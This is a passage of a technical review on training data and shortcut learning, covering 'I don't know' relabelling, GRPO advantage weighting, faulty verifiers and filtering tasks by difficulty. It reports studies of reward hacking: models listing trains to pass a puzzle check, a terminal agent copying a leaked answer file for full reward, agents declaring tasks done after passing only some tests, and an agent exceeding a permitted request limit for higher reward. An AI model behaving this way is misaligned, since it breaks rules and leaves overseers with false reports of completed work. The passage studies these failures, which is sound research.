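GPT-3.5 often wrote true statements about subjects unfamiliar to Llama, and these received high scores. The reward model lacked the knowledge to distinguish them from false ones, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores in general. Llama's own answers about such subjects were mostly wrong and received low scores, so the reward model trained on them learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The benefit came from this safer default rather than from avoiding unfamiliar subjects, since both training sets used the same prompts.

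It is also possible to keep a model near its own distribution without restricting the data. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for predictions that differed from the copy's:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (difference between the copy's predictions and the model's)

This method, *self-distillation*, reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. On 15,000 general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from its peak and self-distillation by 1.7, with no loss in response quality. Self-distillation is a serious alternative to deletion for preventing forgetting, since deletion also prevents the model from learning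 the new facts.

These experiments measure accuracy, factuality and forgetting. They don't test whether training on probable text makes a model less likely to use a shortcut. A model's own solutions could also contain the shortcuts it already uses.

### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

Deleting the questions that a model can't answer leaves it with no examples of how to respond to them. Relabelling keeps those questions in the training data but replaces their answers with an admission of ignorance. A plausible guess then raises the loss, so training discourages guessing, which the original answers might have encouraged.

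Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set that was half Unknown. They report that accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but only on the 58.7% of test questions that the relabelled model answered. Over all questions, the results (in per cent) work out as follows:

| Target for Unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
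| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by about 7 points. Deleting examples left accuracy almost unchanged at the best stopping point, so a model trained on the filtered data would still get more than half the questions wrong. Whether relabelling is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

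The "I don't know" labels must be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues trained one model with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another with the same number of these labels placed at random. The first model gave this answer more often as questions became less familiar, while the second gave it at the same rate for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Relabelling therefore needs the same measurement of capacity as deletion, and an error in that measurement teaches the model to refuse a question it could have answered.

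Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, distinguish two reasons for giving no answer. A problem may contradict itself, making "unsolvable" the correct response for any model, or it may have a solution that this model can't find. They built a dataset of puzzles, mazes and competition mathematics in both solvable and contradictory versions, and trained two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning instead of training them on relabelled text.

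A correct solution or a correctly identified contradiction earns 1 point. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs half a point. If the model instead says that a problem is beyond its capabilities, the reward is

λ · (τ − β)

where β is the model's current pass rate on the problem, τ is a target that rises towards 1 during training, and λ sets the size of the reward. With τ at 0.6, a refusal earns 0.35λ on a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time and loses 0.3λ on one that it solves 90% of the time. The boundary of capacity thus moves as the model improves.

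The 4-billion-weight model solved 43.4% of solvable problems before any training on such puzzles and 69.4% afterwards, and the share of contradictory problems it identified rose from 40.3% to 90.7%. These gains include the effect of puzzle training itself. After equal amounts of training, the model solved 57.7% of solvable problems without contradictory problems or the penalty for false claims of unsolvability, 62.6% with both, and 65.2% with the penalty alone, although the penalty-only version identified only 46.0% of contradictions. Adding contradictory problems without the penalty raised the larger model's accuracy on solvable problems by 2.9 points and lowered the smaller one's by 0.6, so there is little evidence that contradictory problems improve reasoning in general.

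The larger model refused 5.9% of problems before training because of limited ability, and 6.9% afterwards. The gain is clearer among the problems it did not get right, where the share of such refusals rose from about a tenth to a third because the model made far fewer errors after training.

Models can also learn to admit ignorance as a shortcut. When the smaller model was trained with the penalty but without contradictory problems, it almost stopped calling problems unsolvable, and its detection rate fell to 4.2%. When trained with the full method, it identified 95.2% of the blocked mazes in the easier set but solved none of the open ones. A model that called nearly every maze unsolvable would get the same two scores, though Peng and colleagues count the result as successful detection.

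## Do tasks that are too hard teach shortcuts in reinforcement learning?

In the most common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a task teaches the model no shortcut if none of its attempts earns a reward. Hard tasks become harmful when the program that checks the answers, the *verifier*, rewards an attempt that did not do the task as intended. This is a *false-positive reward*, and any reward on a task beyond the model's capacity is of this kind. Experiments have shown that faulty verifiers can teach shortcuts, but there is less evidence that difficult training tasks make the problem worse.

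### How GRPO weighs an attempt

Many developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward *r*, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

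Aᵢ is the attempt's *advantage*. Leaving aside some limits on the size of each step, the update moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · (gradient of the log-probability of attempt *i*)

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a share *p* of the group succeeds, the mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the two possible advantages are:

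success: √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −√(p/(1 − p))

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum over the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success therefore counts almost four times as much as a success in an evenly split group. That is useful if the model has just found a good solution to a hard problem. But *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula gives a lucky guess the same weight as a reasoned answer. The usual limit on step size doesn't prevent this, because it restricts how far an attempt's probability can change in one update but doesn't change the advantage.

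The danger is limited because a problem with one success in 16 has about half the total pull of a problem with eight (last column), and a problem that the model rarely solves produces such a group only occasionally. Some developers also leave out the division by the standard deviation. Beliaev (2026) does so in *Max Out GRPO Signal* because the division inflates the advantage of rare successes. Without it, a lone success has an advantage of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group, so it counts about twice as much instead of four times.

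### Unsolved tasks and false-positive rewards

In supervised training, an example beyond the model's capacity keeps promoting the shortcut, as in Ye and colleagues' graphs, because its loss stays high until the model predicts the given answer. Under GRPO, a task that the model never solves doesn't do this. If all 16 attempts fail, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the task doesn't affect the weights through the reward.

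This protection depends on all-or-nothing rewards. Suppose a programming task has ten tests and the verifier gives a tenth of a point for each one passed. If one of 16 attempts passes a single test and the rest pass none, that attempt again has an advantage of 3.87, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small size of the reward. The model can then learn from a task it never completes, including how to pass one test without working on the others.

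With all-or-nothing rewards, the risk depends on how many of the successes are genuine. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a reward into two parts:

probability of reward = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

Here p_r is the probability that the model reasons its way to the answer, and p_g is the probability that it gets the answer some other way when reasoning fails. Dividing p_r by the whole sum gives the expected share of rewarded attempts that are genuine:

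| Chance of reasoning to the answer | Genuine share if guesses succeed 25% of the time | Genuine share if guesses succeed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 25% | 57% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.8% |

Difficulty matters in this calculation because it lowers p_r. On a four-option question that the model can't work out, GRPO reinforces every lucky guess. The 1% column could also describe a cheat that the model rarely finds by chance. On a task beyond the model's capacity, that cheat would be the only behaviour to earn a reward, usually with an advantage of 3.87.

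Researchers disagree about whether such rewards teach a shortcut. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RLVR tolerates false-positive rewards, and any cheating comes from the starting model. In the other, RLVR amplifies even a trace of initial cheating. The accounts may be compatible if they concern different kinds of error. Lucky guesses on different problems have little in common, so the updates they cause may largely cancel out, whereas a flaw that lets the same trick succeed on many problems repeatedly reinforces one behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that correct attempts at "unlearnable" problems had gradients unlike those from other problems. This fits the explanation, since many of those attempts contained unsound reasoning.

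### Shortcuts on harder tasks

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* provides the most direct evidence that shortcuts become more common as tasks get harder. In its train puzzles, a model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding the rule that identifies them. The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of complexity and allowed one answer per puzzle. They counted a shortcut whenever an answer passed the ordinary check but failed once they renamed the trains. The models took a total of 40 shortcuts at levels 1–10 and 458 at levels 11–20.

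One small model, GPT-5-nano, produced about three quarters of these. The trend doesn't depend on it, since the other models together had 4 shortcuts in the lower half and 128 in the upper half. But the totals don't separate two possible causes. A model might cheat more readily on a hard puzzle, or it might simply fail to find the rule more often and so have more occasions to cheat. The published figures allow a rough check, by dividing the number of shortcuts by the number of puzzles that the model did not solve properly:

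| Model (reasoning effort) | Solved properly, levels 11–15 | Solved properly, levels 16–20 | Shortcuts among the rest, 11–15 | Shortcuts among the rest, 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 74% | 44% | 35% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini (medium) | 50% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini (low) | 26% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 3% | 67% | 76% |

GPT-5-nano's shortcuts rose from 37 at levels 6–10 to 184 at levels 16–20. As a share of the puzzles it didn't solve properly, they rose only from 57% to 76%, so most of the increase came from more frequent failure. This agrees with the researchers' view that models fall back on listing trains when a puzzle is too hard for them to find the rule.

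Failure alone did not produce shortcuts. At low effort, GPT-5-mini solved 8% of the hardest puzzles and produced no shortcuts, but it produced 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. GPT-4o solved 1% of the hardest puzzles and also produced none. No model that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. For OpenAI's models, that classification is a presumption, because the company has not published its training methods. The Olmo models allow a cleaner comparison because their training is openly documented. Olmo-3-32B produced no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13.

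All these counts come from finished models, so we can't tell from them whether training on hard tasks taught the habit. The researchers also ran a training experiment, but they varied the check used to give rewards rather than the difficulty. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the check that renames the trains. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The puzzles were equally hard in both runs, so the faulty check was responsible for the shortcut. Repeating the first run with only easy puzzles would have tested whether difficulty contributed.

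*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, because it kept the tasks the same and changed the model's ability. A *terminal agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on examples of such work, then trained it by reinforcement learning with rewards that gave partial credit. When the fine-tuning examples covered a narrow range of skills, reinforcement learning raised scores on the training tasks and similar ones but lowered scores on other benchmarks. Responses also became shorter, and after reading them the researchers concluded that the agent had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished. After fine-tuning on a wider range of skills, the same reinforcement learning improved the benchmark scores.

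This suggests that a model is less likely to learn a shortcut if it can do the training tasks properly. The evidence is indirect, since Yao and colleagues infer the shortcut from benchmark scores and from reading individual runs, instead of counting how often it occurred. The broader fine-tuning set was also nearly six times as large as the narrow one (78,000 examples against 13,600), so the number of examples could explain part of the difference.

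One of their recorded attempts shows how failure can lead to a shortcut. The task was to recover the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video. The agent extracted frames, cropped them and produced a garbled reconstruction with a similarity of 0.368 to the correct text, below the pass mark of 0.85. It had already found a file containing the correct text, which the designers had left readable by mistake. The agent replaced its reconstruction with the contents of that file and received full reward.

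### Shortcuts on tasks the model can do

The easiest problems in a training set may also be the easiest to guess. Wang and colleagues classified the 7,399 problems they could parse in the MATH training set by the form of their answers. About 56% had answers with a limited number of possibilities, such as a whole number between −100 and 100 or a simple fraction. The share fell from 69.2% at difficulty level 1 to 45.9% at level 5. They conclude that rewards for guessing distort training most on the easy problems that a model is likely to solve early.

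That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages, which describe the form of the answers, not how often a model guessed. Guessing also rarely works on these problems. A random whole number from −10 to 10 has a 4.8% chance of being right. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems. The paper describes this figure as the accuracy of picking one of the ten at random, but a single random pick would be right only about 2% of the time. If a model can reason its way to a small whole-number answer 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, nearly 99% of its rewarded attempts should come from reasoning. If it can do so only 1% of the time, that share falls to about 18%. So rewarded guesses may be more common on hard problems even if guessable answers are more common among easy ones. The finding does establish that difficulty is a poor indicator of how guessable a problem is, so a designer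 would have to check the two separately.

Wang and colleagues also tested SignBalance, a remedy that leaves the training problems unchanged. It gives every success the same weight, however rare it is, and scales the weight of failures to balance the successes. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it raised the average score on eight mathematics tests from 34.2 to 36.6. Most of the gain came from multiple-choice and similar tests, while accuracy on the open-ended MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. With 3 billion parameters, the average rose by only one point. These results are consistent with less reinforcement of lucky guesses, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much the models' reasoning improved.

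*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a simple link between difficulty and shortcut learning. Shen built tasks that a model can complete within the rules but on which it earns more by breaking them. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs using an outside service and is permitted a limited number of requests. The software lets it exceed the limit, which allows it to complete more work and earn a higher reward. For each task, Shen ran examples to confirm that a permitted course of action reaches the goal and that a forbidden one earns more than any permitted one could.

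Shen used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion parameters. On one set of these tasks, the model reached the minimum goal in every attempt, both before and after training. The table gives the percentages of 48 attempts in which the model broke the rules at all, broke them for a higher reward than it could have earned by following them, and completed the task without breaking them.

| Training | Any violation | Profitable violation | Completed within the rules |
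|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 12.5 | 72.9 |
| Reward for work done | 75.0 | 70.8 | 25.0 |
| The same reward, minus 1 for any violation | 8.3 | 0 | 91.7 |

Restricting the training data to tasks within the model's capacity would not have prevented this shortcut, because the model could already do these tasks properly. The shortcut arose because it brought more reward than succeeding by permitted means, not because the model was failing. The penalty worked because it changed which course of action brought the most reward. If a model finds the best course available, any penalty larger than the gap between the best forbidden reward and the best permitted one is enough. But a designer can only penalise violations that the software detects, and Shen's tasks are designed to record every violation.

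Shen also varied the share of training tasks on which breaking the rules increased the reward. After equal amounts of training, profitable violations on the computing task occurred in 18.8% of attempts when a quarter of the tasks were of this kind and in 81.3% when all of them were. With further training, the rate for the model trained on the smaller share reached 97.9% after 128 updates. Diluting the harmful tasks delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Ye and colleagues' graph models, by contrast, tolerated a small share of beyond-capacity graphs. The results probably differ because the shortcut on graphs gives wrong answers that the other training examples penalise, whereas Shen's other tasks permit the extra requests, so training on them does not discourage the shortcut.

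### Filtering out never-solved tasks

Tasks the model never solves can waste a lot of computation. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that more than 35% of problems in their training runs had no correct attempt. At that rate, a developer needs about 1.5 problems for every one that gets a correct attempt. Their method, AERO, makes eight attempts at each problem, then retries the unsolved ones two attempts at a time until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. It also discards many redundant attempts before updating the weights. AERO used about 48% less computation for training than GRPO, with the same or slightly higher accuracy.

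Zhang and colleagues also suggest that unsolved problems hold back performance. They compared two versions of GRPO at successive points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the version's test score relative to the better of the two. This does not establish that unsolved problems lower scores, because a better model leaves fewer problems unsolved, and the same correlation would appear even if those problems had no effect. Successive measurements of one training run also resemble each other, which makes the relationship look more certain than it is. The most important limitation is that the scores measure accuracy, not the use of shortcuts.

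Direct comparisons are inconclusive even for accuracy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards problems on which all attempts get the same reward, but it also differs from GRPO in several other ways. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, DAPO scored two points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly lower with the larger one.

Removing never-solved tasks can still prevent shortcuts when the model would otherwise have found a way to cheat later in training. Suppose it has a 1% chance of cheating successfully on each attempt at a task it can't do properly. A filter that makes 16 attempts before training removes the task 85% of the time. If the task stays in and the model meets it ten times in training, with 16 attempts each time, there is an 80% chance that at least one attempt earns a false-positive reward. In practice the chance would be higher, because each rewarded cheat makes the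 next one more likely. The filter doesn't remove tasks on which the cheat works often enough to succeed during the filter's own attempts.

AERO keeps sampling until the first success, which gives the model more chances to cheat. But it then keeps only one correct and one incorrect attempt, so the success has an advantage of 1 instead of 3.87, and a cheat would be reinforced less. Zhang and colleagues did not measure shortcuts, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

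*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter than most and trains only on problems that the model already solves reliably. The researchers insert a misleading step into one of the model's correct solutions and reward the model for reaching the right answer anyway. Because of the filter, a wrong answer mostly reflects the inserted step rather than an inability to solve the problem. The training tasks were still hard, though. At first the model almost never recovered from the misleading step, so the researchers also had to train it to imitate its own corrections to give it successes to learn from.

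### Filtering out defective tasks

A defective task can reward a shortcut at any level of difficulty. Yao and colleagues examined TMax, a public collection of about 14,400 computer-generated tasks for terminal agents. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, check each task's instructions, verifier and software environment for faults. It classified only 35.8% of the tasks as sound. In 40.4%, the verifier would accept an answer even if the agent hadn't done the work, for instance because it checked only that a file existed or had the right format. Other tasks revealed their own answers, like the one with the news ticker.

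Some verifiers also rejected correct work. One task asked for a web server that listens at a particular address, but the verifier's search pattern did not match the standard way of writing that address. Such a task looks too hard for the model even if the model can do it. If a cheat passes the same verifier, only cheating earns a reward, as on a task that is beyond the model's capacity.

Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 attempt each remaining task twice and removed those it failed both times, which left about 3,500. This step mainly removes tasks that are extremely hard or don't run properly. It does not restrict tasks to the trained models' capacity, because GPT-5.4 is far stronger than those models.

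Their 8-billion-weight agent averaged 12.5 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from TMax raised this to 17.7, and training on the filtered tasks instead raised it to 19.4. Part of the difference may come from a penalty for repeating commands, which they used only with the filtered tasks. In a separate comparison of models with 2 to 27 billion weights, the improvement from training on the filtered tasks was larger than that from training on the full collection, by 106% on one benchmark and 30% on another.

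These gains show that training on fewer, better tasks can produce a more capable agent. The benchmarks measure completed tasks, so they can't tell us how much less often the agent takes shortcuts. Yao and colleagues applied both filters together, so the results don't show whether removing faulty tasks or removing unsolved ones mattered more.

The filter also appears to let many faulty tasks through. Yao and colleagues gave 120 of the tasks to a second language model without showing it GPT-5.4's labels. The two models' labels matched for 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labelled defective, but for only 6 of the 15 it had labelled sound. Fifteen tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

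A developer can also test the verifier itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the verifier before training, which means giving it many unusual or deliberately wrong answers to see which it accepts. This can expose a verifier that runs only the tests visible to the model, or one that treats printed output as proof that a program works. Fuzzing keeps hard tasks in the training data, whereas a filter based on difficulty would discard them. However, it finds only the faults that the trial answers trigger, and a model in training may produce answers that nobody thought to try.

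*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of a training run doesn't help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls. The paper therefore proposes independently checking a sample of answers and using the results to correct the updates. In its experiments on simplified decision problems, this reduced cheating and increased the share of correct answers. If the number of checks is limited, lone successes on hard tasks are a sensible place to start, because they are the most likely to be false positives and GRPO gives them the most weight.

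## When does keeping only the examples a model handles strengthen the shortcut?

Training only on the examples a model gets right can strengthen a shortcut if the model already relies on it. Such a model succeeds where the shortcut works and fails on the exceptions, so the filter removes the examples that contradict the shortcut. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem because they selected graphs by diameter, which doesn't depend on what a trained model has learned. Most of the disconnected graphs, on which the shortcut fails, stayed in their training set. Photographs and text have no comparable measure, so designers use a model's own successes and errors instead.

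### Losing the exceptions

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of animals. In 950 of them the background suggests the right animal, and in the other 50 it suggests a wrong one. A model that relies heavily on backgrounds gets 900 of the 950 right but only 5 of the 50. If the designers keep only the photographs it classifies correctly, 905 remain, and the share with misleading backgrounds falls from 5% to about 0.55%. A rule that uses only the background is now right on 99.4% of the training data instead of 95%.

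In general, the filter multiplies the ratio of conflicting to agreeing examples by

(share of conflicting examples the model gets right) / (share of agreeing examples it gets right)

Here the factor is 10% / 94.7%, or about 0.11, so the ratio falls from 1:19 to 1:180. If the model had learned the intended rule, it would be about equally accurate on both kinds of photograph, and the filter would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. The more a model relies on the shortcut, the more a filter based on its answers skews the data towards examples that fit the shortcut.

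The filter also keeps some photographs it should remove, such as one where the animal is too blurred to recognise but the background reveals the answer.

### Loss early in training

There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a simplified network whose inputs have a core feature, such as a bird, and a spurious one, such as the background. Let α be the share of examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

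β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that push the network towards the spurious feature (α) minus the share that push it away (1 − α). The spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core one when α is 0.95, but twice as strong when α is 0.75. When α is 0.5, no strength is enough.

If the condition holds, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss is below log 2 on every agreeing example and above it on every conflicting one. With two classes, a loss of log 2 means the network gives the right label a probability of one half. A filter applied during this period, with its cut-off at log 2, would keep all 950 agreeing photographs and none of the 50 conflicting ones, however easy the animals were to recognise. The theorem doesn't give the length of this period, and it relies on an approximation that makes training mathematically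 tractable. But Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order of learning in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds, a collection of birds shown against land or water. The network's output responded to the backgrounds well before it responded to the birds.

They even use a within-capacity restriction to create a biased model on purpose. After each pass through the data, they give every example the weight

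exp(−loss / median loss)

An example with no loss gets a weight of 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. The model therefore learns mostly from examples it already handles, which Fazla and Hashemi expect to amplify the shortcut. They then freeze this biased model and train a second one alongside it, which has to learn mainly what the first one missed. They use the two models' losses to score the difficulty of each example's spurious and core features separately.

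Fazla and Hashemi use both scores to choose a small training set. With a tenth of the Waterbirds data, they report an 11.33% improvement in a standard model's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst.

### Easy, ambiguous and hard examples

An older study found that examples a model handles easily make a poor training set by themselves. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model of that period, and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label after every epoch. They call the average of these probabilities the example's *confidence* and their standard deviation its *variability*, and describe three kinds of example:

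- *Easy-to-learn* examples have high confidence and low variability, because the model gets them right throughout training.
- *Hard-to-learn* examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model almost never gets them right.
- *Ambiguous* examples have high variability, because the model's probability for the right label changes a lot during training.

They then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. One of their datasets was WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a gap to fill using common sense. They used the Winograd Schema Challenge, a separately written set of similar problems, for the OOD test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

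| Training examples | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

(The in-distribution scores are lower because an algorithm had filtered that test set to make it harder.)

The model trained on high-confidence examples did worse on both tests than one trained on a random third of the data. Training on the ambiguous third gave an out-of-distribution (OOD) score 1.6 points higher than training on the whole set. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, OOD accuracy was 61.8% with all the data and 63.5% with the ambiguous third.

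These results fit the idea that hard examples contain the exceptions to a shortcut, but they don't establish it, because Swayamdipta and colleagues did not identify a shortcut or count the examples that conflicted with one. Easy examples may instead repeat each other, so that a model learns less from a third of the data chosen from them. The model also gets ambiguous examples right at least some of the time, so the results are equally consistent with the idea that keeping examples near the limit of the model's capacity helps.

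The study also gives two reasons not to train on difficult examples alone. Many hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels. For example, one WinoGrande sentence contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting and asks who was careless, but the label is Amy. Training on only the most ambiguous examples also failed altogether when they made up less than a quarter of the full dataset. Replacing some of them with easy examples allowed the model to learn, but OOD accuracy fell as the share of easy examples grew.

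### Hard examples that carry the shortcut

Removing hard examples can nevertheless weaken a shortcut if those are the examples on which the shortcut helps. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, demonstrate this with a shortcut present in only a small part of the data. They trained a classifier to label faces as male or female. In the training set, a tenth of the men and none of the women wore glasses. This made the classifier much less accurate on women with glasses, although it could not have used glasses to classify most of the men.

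To find out which images teach a network a shortcut, researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network on the unaltered images and used its error on each one early in training as a measure of difficulty. Then they drew a line through 100 images of one class and trained a new network. To test it, they drew the same line through images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the class that had carried the line in training. The network hardly used the line when the 100 training images were the easiest of their class, but relied on it heavily when they were the hardest.

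Removing hard examples can weaken a shortcut because they can supply most of the gradient that teaches it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient on the score of its correct class is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that class. Suppose 100 images contain the line. In 90 of them the object is easy to recognise and *p* reaches 0.99 without the line, so together they contribute 90 · 0.01 = 0.9 to the gradient towards using it. In the other 10 the object is hard to recognise and *p* is only 0.3, so they contribute 10 · 0.7 = 7. Removing those 10 images would eliminate almost nine tenths of the gradient towards the shortcut.

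Mulchandani and Kim therefore remove a small subset of the training data that contains the hard images carrying the shortcut. They report that this reduces reliance on the shortcut without anyone having to know what it is or which images contain it. According to their university's announcement (NC State, 2025), the removal has no significant adverse effects.

The two studies' results are compatible because their hard examples differ in kind. No woman in the training set wore glasses, so removing hard faces could not remove an example that conflicts with the shortcut. The hard faces with glasses resemble connected graphs beyond a transformer's capacity, because the shortcut lowers the loss on both, while the intended rule does so only with difficulty. When a shortcut agrees with most labels, as in Waterbirds, many of the hard examples are those that conflict with it. The amounts removed also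 differ, as Swayamdipta and colleagues discarded two thirds of the data.

The examples responsible for a shortcut have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports on networks that learned a rare shortcut over 70 epochs and were then trained for another 70 without any of the examples that contained it. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the shortcut about as much as before. A likely reason is that once no training image contains the cue, the loss no longer depends on how the network responds to it, so further training doesn't penalise the shortcut.

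### Data without exceptions

Filtering by difficulty can't help if the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on every training example. The fake-news collection that Verma audited comes close to this, because no publisher in it supplied both true and false articles. A classifier that recognises the publisher's style and one that recognises the truth would have the same training loss on the full collection and on any subset of easy or hard articles.

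Verma did not test difficulty filters, but other experiments in the audit suggest that they would achieve little. A simple word-based classifier trained on just 543 articles, 2% of the training set, scored 0.93 out of 1 on new articles from the same collection. Training on the full set with the 1,000 most informative words removed also gave a score of 0.93. The shortcut is spread over so many features of the writing that a model would learn it from almost any selection of articles.

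A larger model did not help either. Verma compared the word-based classifier with DistilBERT, a small transformer of about 66 million parameters, on articles about topics absent from training. The comparison used average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every fake article above every real one.

| Model | Same topics as in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 0.9995 | 0.9475 |
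| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |

DistilBERT was better on familiar topics but lost 12.9 points on new ones, compared with 5.2 for the simpler model. On the new topics, it did worse than the simpler model in all five training runs. It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training topics, so an ordinary validation test would not have revealed the problem. Verma acknowledges testing only one transformer with one training recipe. The new articles also differ from the old ones in more than topic, but any of these differences could expose a classifier that relies on style.

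The remedy is to collect different data. Verma suggests using articles that a single outlet later corrected or retracted, because its true and false stories would share a house style.

An example can also help separate two rules even when its own label fits both. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change at every step according to their neighbours. In one experiment, a cell's next value depended on a pattern of five cells, and Gray excluded the outcomes of 8 of the 32 possible patterns from the training loss. A two-layer transformer trained to predict one step ahead got 63.1% of the excluded outcomes right, about the same as always guessing the more common value.

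When the model instead predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input to the next, it averaged 96.7% and succeeded in all ten runs. A wrong value in a hidden cell spoils the predictions for neighbouring cells one step later, and those predictions do count towards the loss. Gray also checked mathematically that one step leaves the hidden outcomes undetermined, whereas two steps determine them completely. A filter that kept only one-step problems because the model handled them better would therefore have removed all the evidence about the missing part of the rule. However, with a different rule and a shorter training run, the method succeeded in only 8 of 80 attempts.

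### Diversity instead of exceptions

Even when both rules fit the training data equally well, the training process may favour one. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task in which a special symbol, the trigger, appears twice. The model has to repeat the symbol that followed the first trigger. Every training sequence has ℓ filler symbols before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is always in the middle of the sequence. If ℓ is 3, the answer is the fifth symbol and the second trigger is the ninth.

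A model can solve every training sequence by finding the earlier trigger and copying the next symbol, a mechanism called an *induction head*. It can also memorise which position to copy from for each sequence length. The two stretches of filler always have the same length in training, and this positional shortcut fails when their lengths differ.

For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how varied ℓ is. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with a given ℓ, their measure is

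R = (largest value of q_ℓ / ℓ) / (sum of all the values of q_ℓ / ℓ)

The model learns the induction head if R is below a threshold and fails on some OOD sequences if R is above a slightly different one. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger symbols. Variety matters because the positional shortcut needs a separate association for each length, and only sequences of that length strengthen that association, whereas all sequences strengthen the induction head.

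If every training sequence has the same ℓ, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, R is 0.27. If the model does better on short sequences and a filter keeps only those with ℓ from 3 to 5, R rises to 0.43. This makes the shortcut more likely, even though the filter has removed no examples that conflict with it. Kawata and colleagues also found the mixture of lengths that meets the condition R ≤ 1/N with the least computation per sequence. In that mixture, longer sequences are more common, in proportion to ℓ, up to a length of N.

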